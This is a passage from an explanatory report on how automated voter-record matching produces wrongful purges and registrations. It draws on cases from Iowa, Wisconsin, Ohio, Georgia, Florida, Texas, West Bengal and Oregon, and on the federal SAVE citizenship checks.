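States could act on this kind of match through the Interstate Crosscheck Program, which compared member states' voter lists. In 2012 it handled more than 45 million registrations and flagged over a million that shared a first name, last name and birthdate with a registration in another state. Goel and colleagues asked every participating state for its results. Only Iowa could supply them in a usable form, with a marker showing whether the last four digits of the Social Security numbers agreed. Two different people with the same name and birthdate would share those digits only once in 10,000 cases, so the digits can be used to tell which matches were real.

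Of Iowa's 100,140 pairs in 2012, 65% lacked the digits for at least one record. The rest divided as follows:

| | Digits agree (one person) | Digits differ (two people) |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 25,987 | 8,913 |
| Votes on both registrations | 7 | 1,476 |
| Vote on the earlier one only | 2,542 | 1,678 |
| Vote on the later or undated one only | 9,430 | 2,581 |
| No vote on either | 14,008 | 3,178 |

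Crosscheck was fairly good at finding duplicate registrations, since about three-quarters of the pairs with known digits belonged to one person. But it was very bad at finding double voters, since 1,476 of the 1,483 cases where both registrations had a vote involved two different people. The national model predicted almost the same proportion for these states, which is good evidence that the model works.

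Crosscheck advised cancelling the registration with the earlier date when the digits agreed and the middle names were consistent. But the earlier date can belong to the registration the voter still uses. Some states record when a voter first registered and others when someone last edited the entry, and a voter who moves away and comes back may get the old registration again. In Iowa's data, 2,542 people cast their only vote on the earlier registration, while seven voted on both. Cancelling the earlier one could therefore have impeded 363 legitimate votes for every double vote prevented. The 2014 figures give a lower ratio, about 224 to one.

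Indiana enacted a harsher version that required local registrars to cancel the earlier registration when the name and birthdate matched. If both states in each pair had followed that rule, it could also have affected the two-person pairs in the right-hand column. The total would then be as many as 5,700 legitimate votes against the same seven double votes, or about 800 to one.

Some of these people could have registered again, so an impeded vote is not always lost. Iowa's pairs with known digits are also not a random sample of the country. But even if double voting were ten times as common as in these data, the milder rule would still impede about 36 legitimate votes for each double vote it stopped. Anyone who thinks the two errors are equally bad would have to reject it. The failure was that officials used duplicate registrations, which Crosscheck measured tolerably well, as a proxy for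 double votes.

### Wisconsin's suspected movers

The largest programme of this kind is now the Electronic Registration Information Center (ERIC), a nonprofit run by its member states. Morse and colleagues describe how ERIC compares voter lists with licence records, federal death records and postal change-of-address requests. Better data should reduce false matches, but outsiders can't easily check this. ERIC forbids its members to disclose whom it has flagged, partly because of federal privacy law on licence records. In *The racial burden of voter list maintenance errors*, Huber, Meredith and colleagues (2021) found a way around the ban in Wisconsin.

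In October 2017, ERIC flagged 341,855 Wisconsin voters who might have moved. The state sent each one a postcard, and 6,153 people wrote back to confirm their address. Wisconsin is exempt from the federal waiting period, so it removed the other 335,702 from the list immediately. Some of them turned up to vote in the February 2018 primary. The state election commission restored 12,133 registrations because the data used to flag them looked doubtful, and it printed the remaining names in separate poll books for that year's next three elections. Anyone in those books who still lived at the listed address could sign and vote.

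ERIC's flags were secret, so the researchers used Wisconsin's poll books, which are public. They requested the books from a sample of municipalities, extracted the registration numbers with text-recognition software and looked up 60,145 people in the state's voter files from before and after the elections. Of these, 1,695 had voted from the address that ERIC considered out of date. Weighted to represent the whole state, that is about 9,000 of 259,650 people, or 3.5%. Including people who had re-registered at the same address under a new number raises the figure to about 4%.

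This is a minimum, because the method detects an error only if the wrongly flagged person later votes. Only about 41% of everyone on the February list voted in those elections under the same registration number, so the method would have missed many people who had never moved. The poll books also left out the 12,133 voters whom the state had already restored. Among suspected movers who did vote somewhere in Wisconsin, about 9% voted at their old address. The researchers think 9% is probably too high an estimate for everyone in the poll books, because voters who stay put are easier to trace than those who move.

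About 28,000 flags, 8% of the original list, were wrong or probably wrong, counting the people who answered the postcard, the restored registrations and the voters in the poll books. Precision was therefore at most about 92%, far higher than in the hypothetical search for noncitizens, as expected given the higher base rate of moving.

The postcards missed most of the mistakes. The earlier example of treating silence as proof assumed that 30% of eligible voters would fail to reply. In Wisconsin, 6,153 people confirmed their address, but at least 9,700 others who still lived at theirs did not, a non-reply rate of at least 61%. The Postal Service returned 83,743 cards as undeliverable, which is some evidence that the person no longer lives there, while about 252,000 went unanswered. Huber and colleagues suggest that offices treat these two groups differently.

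The errors affected minority voters more than white voters. The researchers estimate that 6.5% of minority voters in the special poll books cast a ballot at the supposedly outdated address, compared with 2.7% of white voters. Wisconsin doesn't record race, so they inferred it from surnames and the make-up of each neighbourhood. Higher turnout among minority voters does not explain the gap. Among suspected movers who voted under their original number, more than 21% of Black voters and 17% of Hispanic voters did so at the old address, compared with about 10% of white voters. Comparing people within the same municipality shrinks the overall gap by about a third.

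The data did not support the researchers' expectation that flats and crowded households were the cause, which they had based on the fact that a missing unit number can make one address look like two. They now suspect that frequent movers have several addresses on record and that the software picks the wrong one as the latest. If so, standardizing address formats would do little for fairness, and an office would need to know how recent each record is.

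Huber and colleagues advise treating an ERIC flag as evidence that "registrants might have moved, rather than evidence that they did move." They do not want states to stop using ERIC, because most of the people it flagged had moved, and leaving them all on the list also has drawbacks.

### A later audit in Ohio

In June 2024 Ohio published the names of 158,857 people it planned to remove from its voter rolls, which let outsiders track their registrations. In *Measuring Mistakes*, Sweeney and Visnaw compared the list with 14 snapshots of the state's voter file taken up to three days before the November election. They found 1,761 people registered again, or still registered, under the same name and address. Allowing for small differences in spelling raised the number to 2,395. They put the share of wrongful removals at between 1% and 1.5%.

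They see this as a possible improvement on the 4% in Wisconsin, but the two lists are hard to compare. Ohio's list consisted mostly of registrations that had been inactive for at least four years, so many voters who hadn't moved had already had a chance to keep their registrations active by voting. Wisconsin removed people within months of flagging them. Some of the difference may therefore come from the longer wait rather than better matching. The Ohio method also counts only people who noticed the problem and fixed it in time.

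Some local rates were much higher than the state average. In Trumbull County, 92 of 1,461 people (6.3%) were back on the list at the same address. In the town of Girard the rate was 9%, though that is only about 11 of 123 people.

### Georgia's exact-match rule

In Georgia, the danger came from missed matches. The state compared each registration application with driver's licence or Social Security records, and a typing error or a different spelling could block the application. Under the first version of the rule, Georgia cancelled almost 35,000 applications between July 2013 and July 2016. Of these applicants, 63.6% were Black and 13.6% were white (Sturgis, 2017, *Lawsuit ends Georgia's onerous voter registration rules as other states consider them*).

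A later version put applications on hold instead. The Campaign Legal Center's *Georgia Moves to Abandon Problematic Exact Match Policy* puts the number on hold before the 2018 elections at more than 50,000. The center's lawyers represented groups suing the state. Georgia softened the rule in 2019. ProPublica's *Nearly 47,000 Voter Registrations Still Flagged Under Georgia’s “Exact Match” Law* reports that flagged voters could by then vote if they showed valid identification at the polls. Errors therefore had much milder consequences, though the software's error rate may have barely changed.

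Political scientist Ted Enamorado tested exact matching on two national voter files, from 2014 and 2015. Every active voter in the first file also appeared in the second, so a perfect method would have linked them all. Exact matching linked only 66%, according to his account on Election Law Blog. He concluded that Georgia's exact-match law could keep tens of thousands of valid voters from casting ballots, and he recommended probabilistic software that estimates how likely each inexact match is to be correct.

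According to Election Law Blog, Michael McDonald, who also studies elections, objected that this "wildly inflates" the number of people affected. His caution is reasonable, because the test measured how often the same person's details differ between two yearly files, while Georgia was comparing new applications with other agencies' records. Its failure rate could have been quite different. But the test shows that disagreement between two records is weak evidence that they belong to different people.

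A Reuters analysis, quoted by Election Law Blog, found Black voters on the pending list at a far higher rate than white voters, and the cause of this gap is also disputed. Experts told PolitiFact that minority voters are more likely to have names with hyphens, suffixes or other punctuation. Activists and state officials agreed that Black applicants more often used paper forms, which are more prone to error, but disagreed about whether applicants or clerks made the mistakes. The answer matters less to an eligible applicant on hold than to the office, because better matching software might tolerate a clerk's typing error, while an online form could prevent it.

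### When the records are old

A correct match can still lead to a wrong flag if one of the records is out of date. *How Fast Stored Household Assignments Go Stale* (Chaudhary, 2026) measured how quickly records become outdated, using North Carolina's voter lists, which give each person a lasting identification number. Chaudhary recorded who lived with whom in 2016 for 3.6 million registrants and checked again eight years later. The 2016 data still contained the current address of 83% of those who remained registered. Within that group, the list of registered voters sharing the home was exactly right for only 32%.

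Making the matcher stricter helped mainly by selecting people who had not moved. Replacing its links between people with perfect ones changed the share of correct households by only about a tenth of a percentage point. The study did not test removals, and a household is harder to get right than a single address, but the results are still a reason to distrust any flag based on someone else in the home moving, such as a postal request covering a whole family.

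Matching software can also miss true links. In *The Illusion of an Automated German Census*, Schnell and Weiand (2026) simulated a population of 80 million and linked its official registers by details such as name and birthdate, with varying amounts of error and ageing. In some plausible scenarios, the software missed between 500,000 and one million true links per register, though the results depend on the assumed error rates. One million is a little over 1% of that population. If an election office treated a missing link as a sign of ineligibility, a 1% miss rate would lead it to flag 20,000 eligible people on a list of two million, even though most people would call software with that miss rate accurate.

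Morse and colleagues argue for more matching, with better data. They want states to copy Social Security numbers from licence records into voter files, as several have done. That would settle many of the pairs that Crosscheck left unresolved and help offices find real moves. Since 2013, ERIC has identified more than 28 million people whose licence showed a newer address than their voter registration. But a shared number cannot show whether an address is still current. Voting Rights Lab's *Modernize Voter List Maintenance, Don’t Nationalize It* (2026) attributes database mismatches in North Carolina mostly to name changes and typing errors. Officials there were trying to correct the records on a system almost 30 years old.

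### Errors that voting records miss

None of these audits counts a wrongful removal as an error if the voter finds their name missing and goes home, or had no plans to vote that year. The method therefore works worst where wrongful removals discourage people most, and a low measured error rate could mean either that the flags were accurate or that wrongly removed voters gave up.

The audits of movers also measure only one side of the trade-off. Sweeney and Visnaw define a "missed removal rate" for outdated registrations that stay on the list but did not measure it. Without it, it is unclear whether Ohio's 1% reflects good matching or a cautious choice of whom to flag. The Crosscheck study is more useful for setting an objective because it counted both the double votes a rule would stop and the legitimate votes it would impede.

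A statistical estimate cannot identify which flags are wrong. Goel and colleagues estimated that about 97% of matching vote pairs were coincidences, but they cannot tell whether a particular pair was. They suggest that their method could also be used when officials announce that many names on a list of possible noncitizens appear on the voter list, to estimate how many of those people are really registered.

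Access to data is another obstacle. These studies depended on one state's ability to produce a file, another's unusual poll books and a third's decision to publish its list. In *The Future of Voter Registration*, Kim, Meredith and colleagues (2023) doubt that academics can do the necessary research alone and call for partnerships with election officials.

An election office can check a sample of its own flags first instead of waiting for votes. If staff confirm that 300 randomly chosen flags are all correct, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the flags are wrong. On a list as long as Wisconsin's, up to about 3,400 people could still be wrongly flagged, and the office would need separate samples to learn whether most of them were in one town or group.

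## Case records of mistaken purges

Court files and official inquiries can show things that a statistical audit cannot, such as why an office chose a bad rule and why nobody stopped it. They don't show how often purges go wrong, because lawyers sue and commissions investigate only when something has visibly failed. Accurate purges and unnoticed bad ones leave no such record. It helps to ask the same questions of each case.

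| | Target | Proxy | Who checked | Who had to act | How errors came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida, 2000 | Voters with felony convictions | A similar name in conviction records | County supervisors | Usually the voter | Spot checks, appeals, voters turned away |
| Texas, 2019 | Noncitizens | An old driver's licence record | Counties, after the announcement | The voter | Counties and lawsuits |
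| Ohio, 2019 | Voters who had died, moved or registered twice | Often, years of inactivity | County boards | The voter | Volunteers reading a published list |
| West Bengal, 2025–2026 | Doubtful registrations | A mismatch with the 2002 voter list | Election officers, then judges | The voter | Hearings, press reports, appeals |
| Oregon, 2024 | Citizens to register | A clerk's entry for an identity document | Motor vehicle staff | The person registered | The agency's own review |

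### Florida's felon list

In Miami's 1997 mayoral election, people cast ballots in the names of the dead, and some people with felony convictions voted unlawfully. Florida's legislature then required the state to hire a private company to help clean its voter lists. At the time, Florida permanently barred people with felony convictions from voting unless the state restored their rights.

The company DBT Online compared Florida's voter list with conviction records under rules that the state chose. *Voting Irregularities in Florida During the 2000 Presidential Election*, by the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights, reports sworn testimony about those rules. Last names had to be only 90% alike. Nicknames counted as matches, and first and middle names could come in either order, so Deborah Ann matched Ann Deborah. County election supervisors had asked for matches as exact as possible, and a DBT vice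 president testified that the company had also recommended narrower rules. But Emmett Mitchell, a lawyer for the state, wanted to "capture more names that possibly aren't matches" and let the supervisors make the final decision.

A wide search followed by a careful check can be a reasonable design. Here, the software's objective was to miss as few people with convictions as possible, and protecting eligible voters depended entirely on 67 county offices. When the company offered more training for those offices in April 2000, state staff replied that they were swamped and did not think the training was necessary.

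The corrected list of May 2000 named 173,127 people, 57,746 of them as felons. An earlier version had included about 8,000 people whose Texas convictions were only for misdemeanours. The state's elections director believed no one lost their registration because of that mistake, but two state legislators said the correction came too late and many voters found out on election day.

DBT reported 99.9% confidence in its method after staff checked 6,760 records by hand and found five errors. According to the Commission, this test measured how often the method failed to identify people who belonged on the purge list. A method can do well on that test and still put thousands of eligible voters on the list.

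The evidence suggests that precision was much worse, though this evidence is also much rougher. Leon County could confirm only 34 of nearly 700 names, according to a press report that the legislators cited. About 5,000 people contacted the state's law enforcement department to appeal, and roughly half of them had no Florida felony conviction. These figures may overstate the errors, because a name that a county can't confirm may still be correct, people with good grounds are more likely to appeal, and some of those who appealed may have had convictions in other states. Hillsborough County's supervisor estimated that 15% of removals there were mistakes. Counties didn't have to report which voters they removed because of the list, so no one can calculate a reliable statewide figure.

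Some eligible voters were wrongly flagged even though the software had found the right person, and more accurate matching would have flagged them more reliably. Mitchell told DBT that people convicted in certain other states had to apply to Florida for clemency, even if those states had restored their rights automatically. Two Florida appeals courts had already held that a person who arrives in Florida with civil rights intact does not need to apply, though neither case was specifically about voting. The state's clemency office confirmed this in writing only after the Commission's hearings.

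Counties treated flagged voters differently. Miami-Dade's letter said the office would remove the recipient in 30 days unless it received information showing a mistake. Leon County's letter said, "We do not know if this list is accurate," but still threatened to remove voters who did not reply. Broward County had written to people on the 1998 list and left those who did not answer on the rolls. In 2000, Broward and Palm Beach refused to use the list. Miami-Dade's supervisor, David Leahy, called the burden of proof "kind of a reverse process" and worried that his office was removing eligible people who had never received the letter or did not understand it.

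Human checks also introduced errors. When a voter in Madison County appealed, staff at the law enforcement department took the wrong name from the form and sent a letter about a felony conviction to the county's election supervisor, who had no such conviction. Willie D. Whiting, a clergyman in Tallahassee, learned at his polling place that the county had confused him with Willie J. Whiting, who was born two days later. He voted only after threatening to call a lawyer.

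Two members of the Commission, Thernstrom and Redenbaugh (2001), dissented in *The Florida Election Report*, writing that the majority's report had "little basis in fact" and relied on a deeply flawed statistical analysis. This is a serious objection to the Commission's broader conclusions, but the matching rules and the county letters are known from documents and sworn testimony, not from the statistical analysis.

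Florida prepared another felon list in 2004 and scrapped it after reporters found that it left out most felons who had described themselves as Hispanic. Journalists had also found eligible voters on the list whose voting rights the state had restored (Sun Journal, 2004).

### Texas's citizenship advisory

In January 2019, Texas's secretary of state, David Whitley, told counties to investigate about 95,000 registered voters as possible noncitizens. The Austin Chronicle (2019) reports that 58,000 of them had voted at some point.

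Whitley's office had compared the voter list with driver's licence records. An immigrant may get a licence as a permanent resident, become a citizen a year later and lawfully register to vote. Justia's *Federal District Court Blocks Texas Voter Roll Purge* explains that the licence file can still list her as a noncitizen until she renews. The resulting list included Julieta Garibay, one of the plaintiffs, who had registered after becoming a citizen and had voted in 2018, according to the complaint published by MALDEF (2019), a Latino civil rights organisation.

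The Dallas Observer reports that before the weekend was over, the secretary's office told some counties not to act on the list because it might contain naturalised citizens. Whitley at first blamed the licensing agency, but later apologised for failing to confirm that the process was accurate before the announcement.

In February 2019, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas found in *Texas League of United Latin American Citizens v. Whitley* that 25,000 of the 98,000 names on the list should never have been there. Officials had so far identified about 80 people who were ineligible, fewer than one in 1,000. More checking might have raised that count, which was only a month old, but even ten times as many would have left the list's precision below 1%.

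The share of past voters on the Texas list might have been a warning. About 61% of the people on it had voted, compared with 20–23% of the suspected noncitizens that Ohio and Virginia counted. One would expect a high rate if most of the people were ordinary citizens, though the figures cover different periods. Checking a small random sample would have been a better test. If 25,000 of the 98,000 names were plainly wrong, a sample of 20 would have had a 99.7% chance of including at least one of them.

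Judge Fred Biery accepted that the state had acted in good faith but called its letters to voters "ham-handed and threatening". He moved the burden of proof from the voter to the state by barring counties from removing anyone on the list, or demanding proof of citizenship, without the court's approval and a conclusive showing that the person was ineligible.

Under the order, counties could still look for noncitizens as long as they did not contact the people on the list. Some local officials proposed comparing the list with the names of people who had recently become citizens, according to The Texas Tribune's *Federal judge temporarily blocks Texas from purging voters in citizenship review* (2019). Biery also let the state keep making monthly lists from licence and registration applications filed at about the same time. These lists are a better proxy for noncitizenship because fewer people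 become citizens between two forms filed close together than between forms filed years apart. Texas settled the case that spring and withdrew the advisory.

Designers of new citizenship checks could have learned from Florida's in 2012. It began with a list of about 180,000 possible noncitizens and ended with 85 ineligible people, the plaintiffs' lawyer told the Texas court. Florida eventually abandoned that programme too.

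### Ohio publishes its removal list

In the summer of 2019, Ohio's secretary of state, Frank LaRose, released the names of 235,000 people due to lose their registrations in September. This was probably the first time a state had published such a list in advance, according to State of Elections (2019), an election law blog at William & Mary. LaRose's office combined lists from 88 county boards, each with its own procedures, and sent the result to voting rights groups. The New York Times' *Ohio Was Set to Purge 235,000 Voters* reports that officials had flagged the listed voters as dead, living elsewhere or registered twice.

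Jen Miller, director of the League of Women Voters of Ohio, found her own name on the state's 2019 purge list even though she had voted three times the year before, Truthout reports. A reporting mistake put 20,000 voters in Franklin County on the list, according to CityBeat. The League of Women Voters reports that officials there found about 1,100 more people who had signed petitions, which Ohio counts as voter activity, and that officials elsewhere blamed a software vendor for errors. The League's *Ohio's scheduled September 6, 2019 voter purge* (2019), a letter from voting groups, describes nearly 1,300 people whom four counties had wrongly added.

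State of Elections puts the total number of errors at over 40,000, or about 17% of the list. This should not be treated as the matching software's error rate. Ohio eventually removed 194,000 registrations, about 41,000 fewer than planned, but the difference includes people who updated their details because of the publicity. LaRose's office also said that the voters affected by the data errors were never in danger of removal. If later checks would have caught all the errors, the published list exaggerated the harm. That can't be tested now, because volunteers found the errors before those checks could.

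LaRose called the release "crowdsourcing", and even groups that criticised the purge agreed that releasing the list helped. The Fair Elections Center's *State Seeking Information Regarding Voter Registration Cancellations* (2019) credited his openness with exposing errors that could have removed active voters. Publication showed the list to people who had no reason to trust the software and who knew facts it lacked. Miller knew immediately that her entry was wrong, though no volunteer could tell so quickly whether a stranger who had not voted for six years still lived at the same address.

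Many mistakes also remained in the list after its publication. Representative Sweeney, a Democrat, compared the list with voter files and county address records. Her results, posted on the Ohio House of Representatives website, show at least 2,143 improper removals across Lucas, Cuyahoga, Hamilton and Summit counties by mid-September. Sweeney was a political opponent of LaRose, but she used data from his office and the county boards.

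Ohio had carried out another purge that January without publishing the names in advance. After the errors in the summer list came to light, LaRose's office did not check the January removals. Reporters did, and found at least 17 active voters in five counties whom officials had removed by mistake, according to the League's account. The true number may be higher, because hardly anyone had looked for errors.

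Publishing a list can harm the people named on it. Broward County's supervisor kept the word "felon" out of her 1998 letters in case someone else opened them, and a public list of suspected noncitizens could expose people to worse than embarrassment. An office could reduce that harm by publishing names without reasons, or by letting voters look up only their own entries. The second option would have let Miller find her own entry, but not look for patterns across the whole list.

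### India's "logical discrepancies"

India's Election Commission began a Special Intensive Revision of voter lists in 2025, starting in the state of Bihar. According to Scroll, West Bengal had about 76 million voters, and its draft list of December 2025 left out over 5.8 million people because officials believed they had died or moved away, or for other reasons. The Commission then examined the voters still on the list.

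The Commission had asked voters to link themselves, or an older relative, to an entry in the 2002 voter list. The Reporters' Collective, an Indian investigative group, reports that software compared these claims with a digitised copy of the old list. The software found no link for about 3.2 million voters, fewer than the Commission had expected. The Commission then used it to look for "logical discrepancies" among voters already linked to the old list.

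The rules appear in a January order by the Supreme Court of India, in *Mostari Banu v. The Election Commission of India* (2026). They flagged mismatches in the father's name, implausible age differences between voters and their parents or grandparents, and more than six children linked to the same person. Someone who falsely claims a stranger as a parent may produce an impossible age gap, and a ring of false claimants might all name the same parent. But large families and badly recorded ages produce the same results. The rules flagged about 13.6 million people, or 18% of the state's voters.

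Many mismatches came from translation. The Reporters' Collective found that the software converted Bengali names into English before comparing them, so the surname Xalxo became "Khalkho" and no longer matched. Krishnan's *Logical discrepancy but illogical interim orders?* describes a member of parliament named Banerjee whose son came under suspicion because the old record used Bandopadhyay, the Bengali form of the same name. The Nobel laureate Amartya Sen received a notice because he was recorded as less than 15 years younger than one of his parents. The Reporters' Collective also found the most discrepancies in districts with large Muslim populations, where all but a few voters had initially been linked to the 2002 list.

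The Commission told the Supreme Court that it did not generate notices automatically and that local registration officers signed each one "after application of mind". But two officers told The Reporters' Collective that each of them, with a few deputies, was signing 4,000 to 5,000 notices a day. At 4,000 notices in an eight-hour day, one person would have about seven seconds for each, and four people would have less than half a minute. The officers spoke anonymously, but a senior official also said it was nearly impossible to reject notices selectively at that volume.

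Local staff had an incentive to approve the software's flags rather than use what discretion they had, whatever the official instructions were. One officer said he had served a notice for every discrepancy, even a single syllable, because "I will not risk it." Another thought that half of the people summoned in his area could have stayed at home if the Commission had let him choose. Staff could get into trouble for sparing someone who later proved ineligible, but not for issuing an unnecessary summons, which took a day of the voter's time.

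In January the Court ordered officials to display the flagged names in public places, give voters ten more days and let them send a representative to a hearing. In February it handed the cases to judges. Verdictum's *Supreme Court Modifies Its Order In West Bengal SIR Matter* (2026) reports that 250 judges would have needed 80 days to decide the 8 million cases then expected, which is 400 per judge per day. The Court brought in more judges, who finished over 6 million cases by early April.

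By then the state had removed nearly 9.1 million people, or 11.9% of its voters, according to Scroll's *Bengal*. Most were removed before the judges began. *Can't Interfere with Poll Results* (Roy, 2026) reports that the Commission defended its rules by pointing out that the judges had rejected 47% of the cases before them. That is far better than one in 1,000, and it would be strong evidence for the rules if the judges had had time to investigate. But a rejection could also mean that an eligible person had failed to produce the right document for a hurried judge. Justice Joymalya Bagchi remarked that 70% accuracy would be excellent for anyone reading 1,000 documents a day. At that rate, the judges would have decided about 1.8 million cases wrongly, either by rejecting eligible voters or by accepting ineligible ones.

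The Supreme Court of India had set up 19 appeal tribunals to catch such mistakes. They opened on 13 April, ten days before voting began, with more than 3.4 million appeals waiting. That same day, the Court ruled that excluded people could vote only if they won their appeals in time. It reasoned that if people could vote while their appeals were pending, those who had objected to someone else's inclusion could demand that the person be barred from voting while the objection was pending. The Court could have treated the two groups alike by letting everyone with an undecided case vote. The choice between those rules depends on whether it is worse to turn away an eligible voter or to let an ineligible person vote. Under the rule the Court chose, wrongly excluded voters lost their vote if the tribunals didn't decide their appeals in time.

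Four months later, the tribunals had decided about 2% of the appeals. Chatterjee's *West Bengal SIR* reports that 75,443 of those ended with the voter on the list and 7,339 with the voter off it. According to Jain's *West Bengal SIR* (2026), lawyers told the Court that over 90% of decisions had favoured excluded voters. People with good evidence may have appealed more often or obtained earlier hearings, so this does not mean that 90% of the removals were wrong. But it makes it hard to believe that the judges' review had made the list reliable.

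About 81% of the appeals seek to remove more people, while only around 700,000 challenge an exclusion, according to Hindustan Times' *81% pleas before Bengal post-SIR tribunals seek cuts, not inclusion* (2026). The tribunals had decided 126,194 appeals by 21 September, with 3.7 million pending, as Hindustan Times' *In Bengal, voters await their fate* (2026) reported in late November. At their August and September pace of nearly 1,000 a day, the tribunals would need more than ten years to clear the whole backlog, or about two years to hear only the exclusion cases.

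The election went ahead in April, and the governing Trinamool Congress lost. The Commission rejected the claim that the judges' deletions had cost the party 31 seats. *Wrong To Say SIR Adjudicated Deletions Led To Trinamool Loss* (Jain, 2026) reports the Commission's reply that deletions also exceeded the winning margin in 21 seats that Trinamool won. This weakens the argument that the deletions favoured one party, since nobody knows how the people removed would have voted.

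The Supreme Court has upheld the revision in Bihar, which did not initially use the discrepancy rules. In late October, the Court said it had allowed the rules in West Bengal only as an interim measure and had not decided whether they were legal, according to Roy's *We are yet to decide on validity of logical discrepancy in SIR*. The Commission has moved on to Delhi, where petitioners are challenging a requirement that voters left off the draft list declare themselves first-time applicants to get back on.

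### Oregon's error in the other direction

Oregon made the opposite mistake by automatically registering more than a thousand people who had not shown proof of citizenship. Its motor vehicle agency disclosed in 2024 that it had sent their details to election officials. Oregon issues ordinary driver's licences without requiring proof of lawful presence, so its clerks handle many foreign passports. Clerks had recorded some of these as US passports, and the software accepted the entries as evidence of citizenship.

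Oregon's procedure made the error harder to catch. The state mails people a card that lets them decline registration, and registers anyone who does not return it. People who did not respond were therefore added to the list, whereas in Miami-Dade they were removed. The agency found the mistake by reviewing its own records. Officials then made the registrations inactive and wrote to the people affected, only a handful of whom had voted. Some turned out to be citizens whose records lacked proof of citizenship.

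Missed ineligible registrations are harmful even though they result in few votes. A noncitizen who never asked to register may take an official ballot as permission to vote, and then face prosecution or deportation. The weight given to these errors should reflect that harm as well as the harm to the election.

Stricter checking is easier to justify in automatic registration than in a purge. If Oregon's software does not register an eligible person automatically because a document is unclear, that person can still register by filling in a form. A voter whom the state removes by mistake may not know they need to fill in a form.

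## The federal SAVE citizenship check in use, 2025–2026

By spring 2026, states had run about 60 million voter records through SAVE (Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements), the federal service that flagged Anthony Nel in Texas. That is more than Crosscheck handled in 2012. U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), runs the service. The SAVE Act is a separate bill that would require people to show documents proving their citizenship when they register to vote.

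### A benefits check becomes a voter check

SAVE began in 1987 to help agencies that provide unemployment insurance or health care check whether immigrants were eligible. It holds no citizenship records of its own. The American Immigration Council's *Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements (SAVE)* (2026) describes it as a tool for querying other federal databases, so it repeats whatever mistakes they contain.

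*Evaluating How the USCIS SAVE System Performs in Practice* (Friedman and Orey, 2026) explains why election offices rarely used SAVE before 2025, although it was available to them. Offices had to pay for each query, enter voters one at a time, and supply each person's DHS immigration number, which people don't give when they register to vote. SAVE also did not search Social Security records, so it returned nothing about citizens born in the United States.

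In March 2025 President Trump ordered DHS to give states free access to federal citizenship data. USCIS dropped the fees, let offices upload thousands of records at once, and connected SAVE to Social Security records and later to passport records. An office can now search with a name, a date of birth and the last four digits of a Social Security number. ProPublica and The Texas Tribune reported that David Jennings, a senior USCIS official, said on a call, "We tested it and deployed it to our users in two weeks." DHS did not publish its notice of the change, *Privacy Act of 1974; System of Records*, until the end of October, and by then states had submitted more than 46 million queries. A year later, 101 election offices in 29 states had signed up.

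The overhaul also changed whom SAVE was checking. Benefits offices looked up applicants with immigration numbers, nearly all born abroad. A state that uploads its whole voter list is mostly looking up people who have been citizens since birth. The base rate of noncitizens is therefore far lower, and by the formula given earlier, the same error rate produces much lower precision.

### How a citizen comes back as a noncitizen

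A woman might move to the United States at 25 as a permanent resident and get a Social Security number that year. The Social Security Administration would correctly record her as a noncitizen. If she became a citizen at 32 and then registered to vote with the last four digits of her number, her Social Security record might still list her as a noncitizen.

When the state uploads its list, SAVE first checks her Social Security record, which still lists her as a noncitizen. It then searches other databases for more recent information. The best evidence of her naturalisation is in DHS files, but a USCIS employee told Missouri officials in December 2025 that searching those files required a DHS number, which SAVE could not always find. If that search fails, SAVE relies on the outdated record and flags her to the state.

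Nel's case is harder because DHS has no correct record for better matching to find. A child who is a permanent resident (a green card holder) automatically becomes a citizen when a parent naturalises, without applying. Unless the family later asks for a certificate of citizenship, DHS may still list the child as a permanent resident. A passport may be the only federal proof of citizenship, and SAVE had no access to passport data when Texas and Missouri ran their first searches. After USCIS added that data, at least one Missouri voter's result changed from noncitizen to citizen.

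NPR's *Trump's SAVE tool is looking for noncitizen voters* quotes a USCIS fact sheet warning that SAVE may be unable to confirm such people's citizenship. SAVE then returns the record to the election office, which should look for typing errors or ask the voter. A failure to confirm citizenship is therefore different from a record of noncitizenship, and an office that puts both on one list of suspected noncitizens treats missing information as evidence of noncitizenship.

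SAVE has further stages of review for doubtful cases. But states use searches by Social Security number to check voter lists, and DHS acknowledged in an October 2025 privacy assessment that these searches do not allow "a second and third step review." So DHS made SAVE available for checking tens of millions of people while leaving further review of doubtful cases to state and county offices.

### What the searches found

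| | Records | SAVE result | What later checks showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All states, to January 2026 | 49.5 million searched | About 10,000 referred to investigators | Some were citizens |
| Texas | Over 18 million searched | 2,724 flags | Over 5% were citizens in 97 counties |
| Louisiana | 2.96 million on the list | 403 flags | 83 had voted since the 1980s |
| Utah | 71,256 searched | 8,917 not confirmed as citizens | 27 noncitizens and 25 probable ones, including people SAVE did not check |
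| Georgia | 8.1 million on the list | 2,549 flags | Most were not yet registered |

FactCheck.org's *Flaws in Government Tool to ID Noncitizen Voters* gives the national figure, which works out to about one referral for every 5,000 records. By March, according to The Washington Times (2026), DHS had flagged more than 25,000 names and referred more than 20,000, though neither number is a count of noncitizens. Referrals had doubled while the number of records searched had risen by only about a fifth, which suggests that DHS had changed how it searched or whom it referred.

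The Texas figure of 5% is a minimum, since ProPublica and the Tribune could count only people whose citizenship someone had confirmed. In Denton County, for example, 14 of the 84 flagged voters proved that they were citizens, by NPR's count, and another 14 had stated on their registration forms that they were not. The county cancelled the other 56 registrations because those voters had not replied. Precision was therefore somewhere between 17%, if all 56 were citizens, and 83%, if none were. The Tribune later put the number of proven citizens at 12, and Frank Phillips, who runs the county's elections, suspected that most people on the list were citizens.

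Reports disagree on how many of the 97 voters flagged in Travis County had already proved their citizenship to the state's driver's licence agency. ProPublica and the Tribune found 11, while the Washington Times, citing the county, gives 65. SAVE's precision there would be at most 89% by the first count and at most 33% by the second.

Many of the people flagged in Texas were unlikely to affect an election. Chris McGinn, the head of the state's association of county election officials, heard from 112 counties and told NPR that more than half of those flagged appeared to be inactive and never to have voted. Staff had also registered people who stated on their forms that they were not citizens. Offices should correct these ineligible registrations, but someone reading the original forms could have found them without SAVE.

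In Georgia, state and federal officials disagreed about whom to count. The Georgia State Election Board's *DHS Report* (2026) lists 2,549 "noncitizen registrants" as of 22 June. *Most ‘noncitizen voters’ DHS found in Georgia were never voters at all* (Groves, 2026) reports the secretary of state's reply that most of them had only applied to register, and that their applications were "pending" while the state looked into their citizenship. Others had been registered until the state received DHS's notice and made them pending too. Only about 150 had ever voted.

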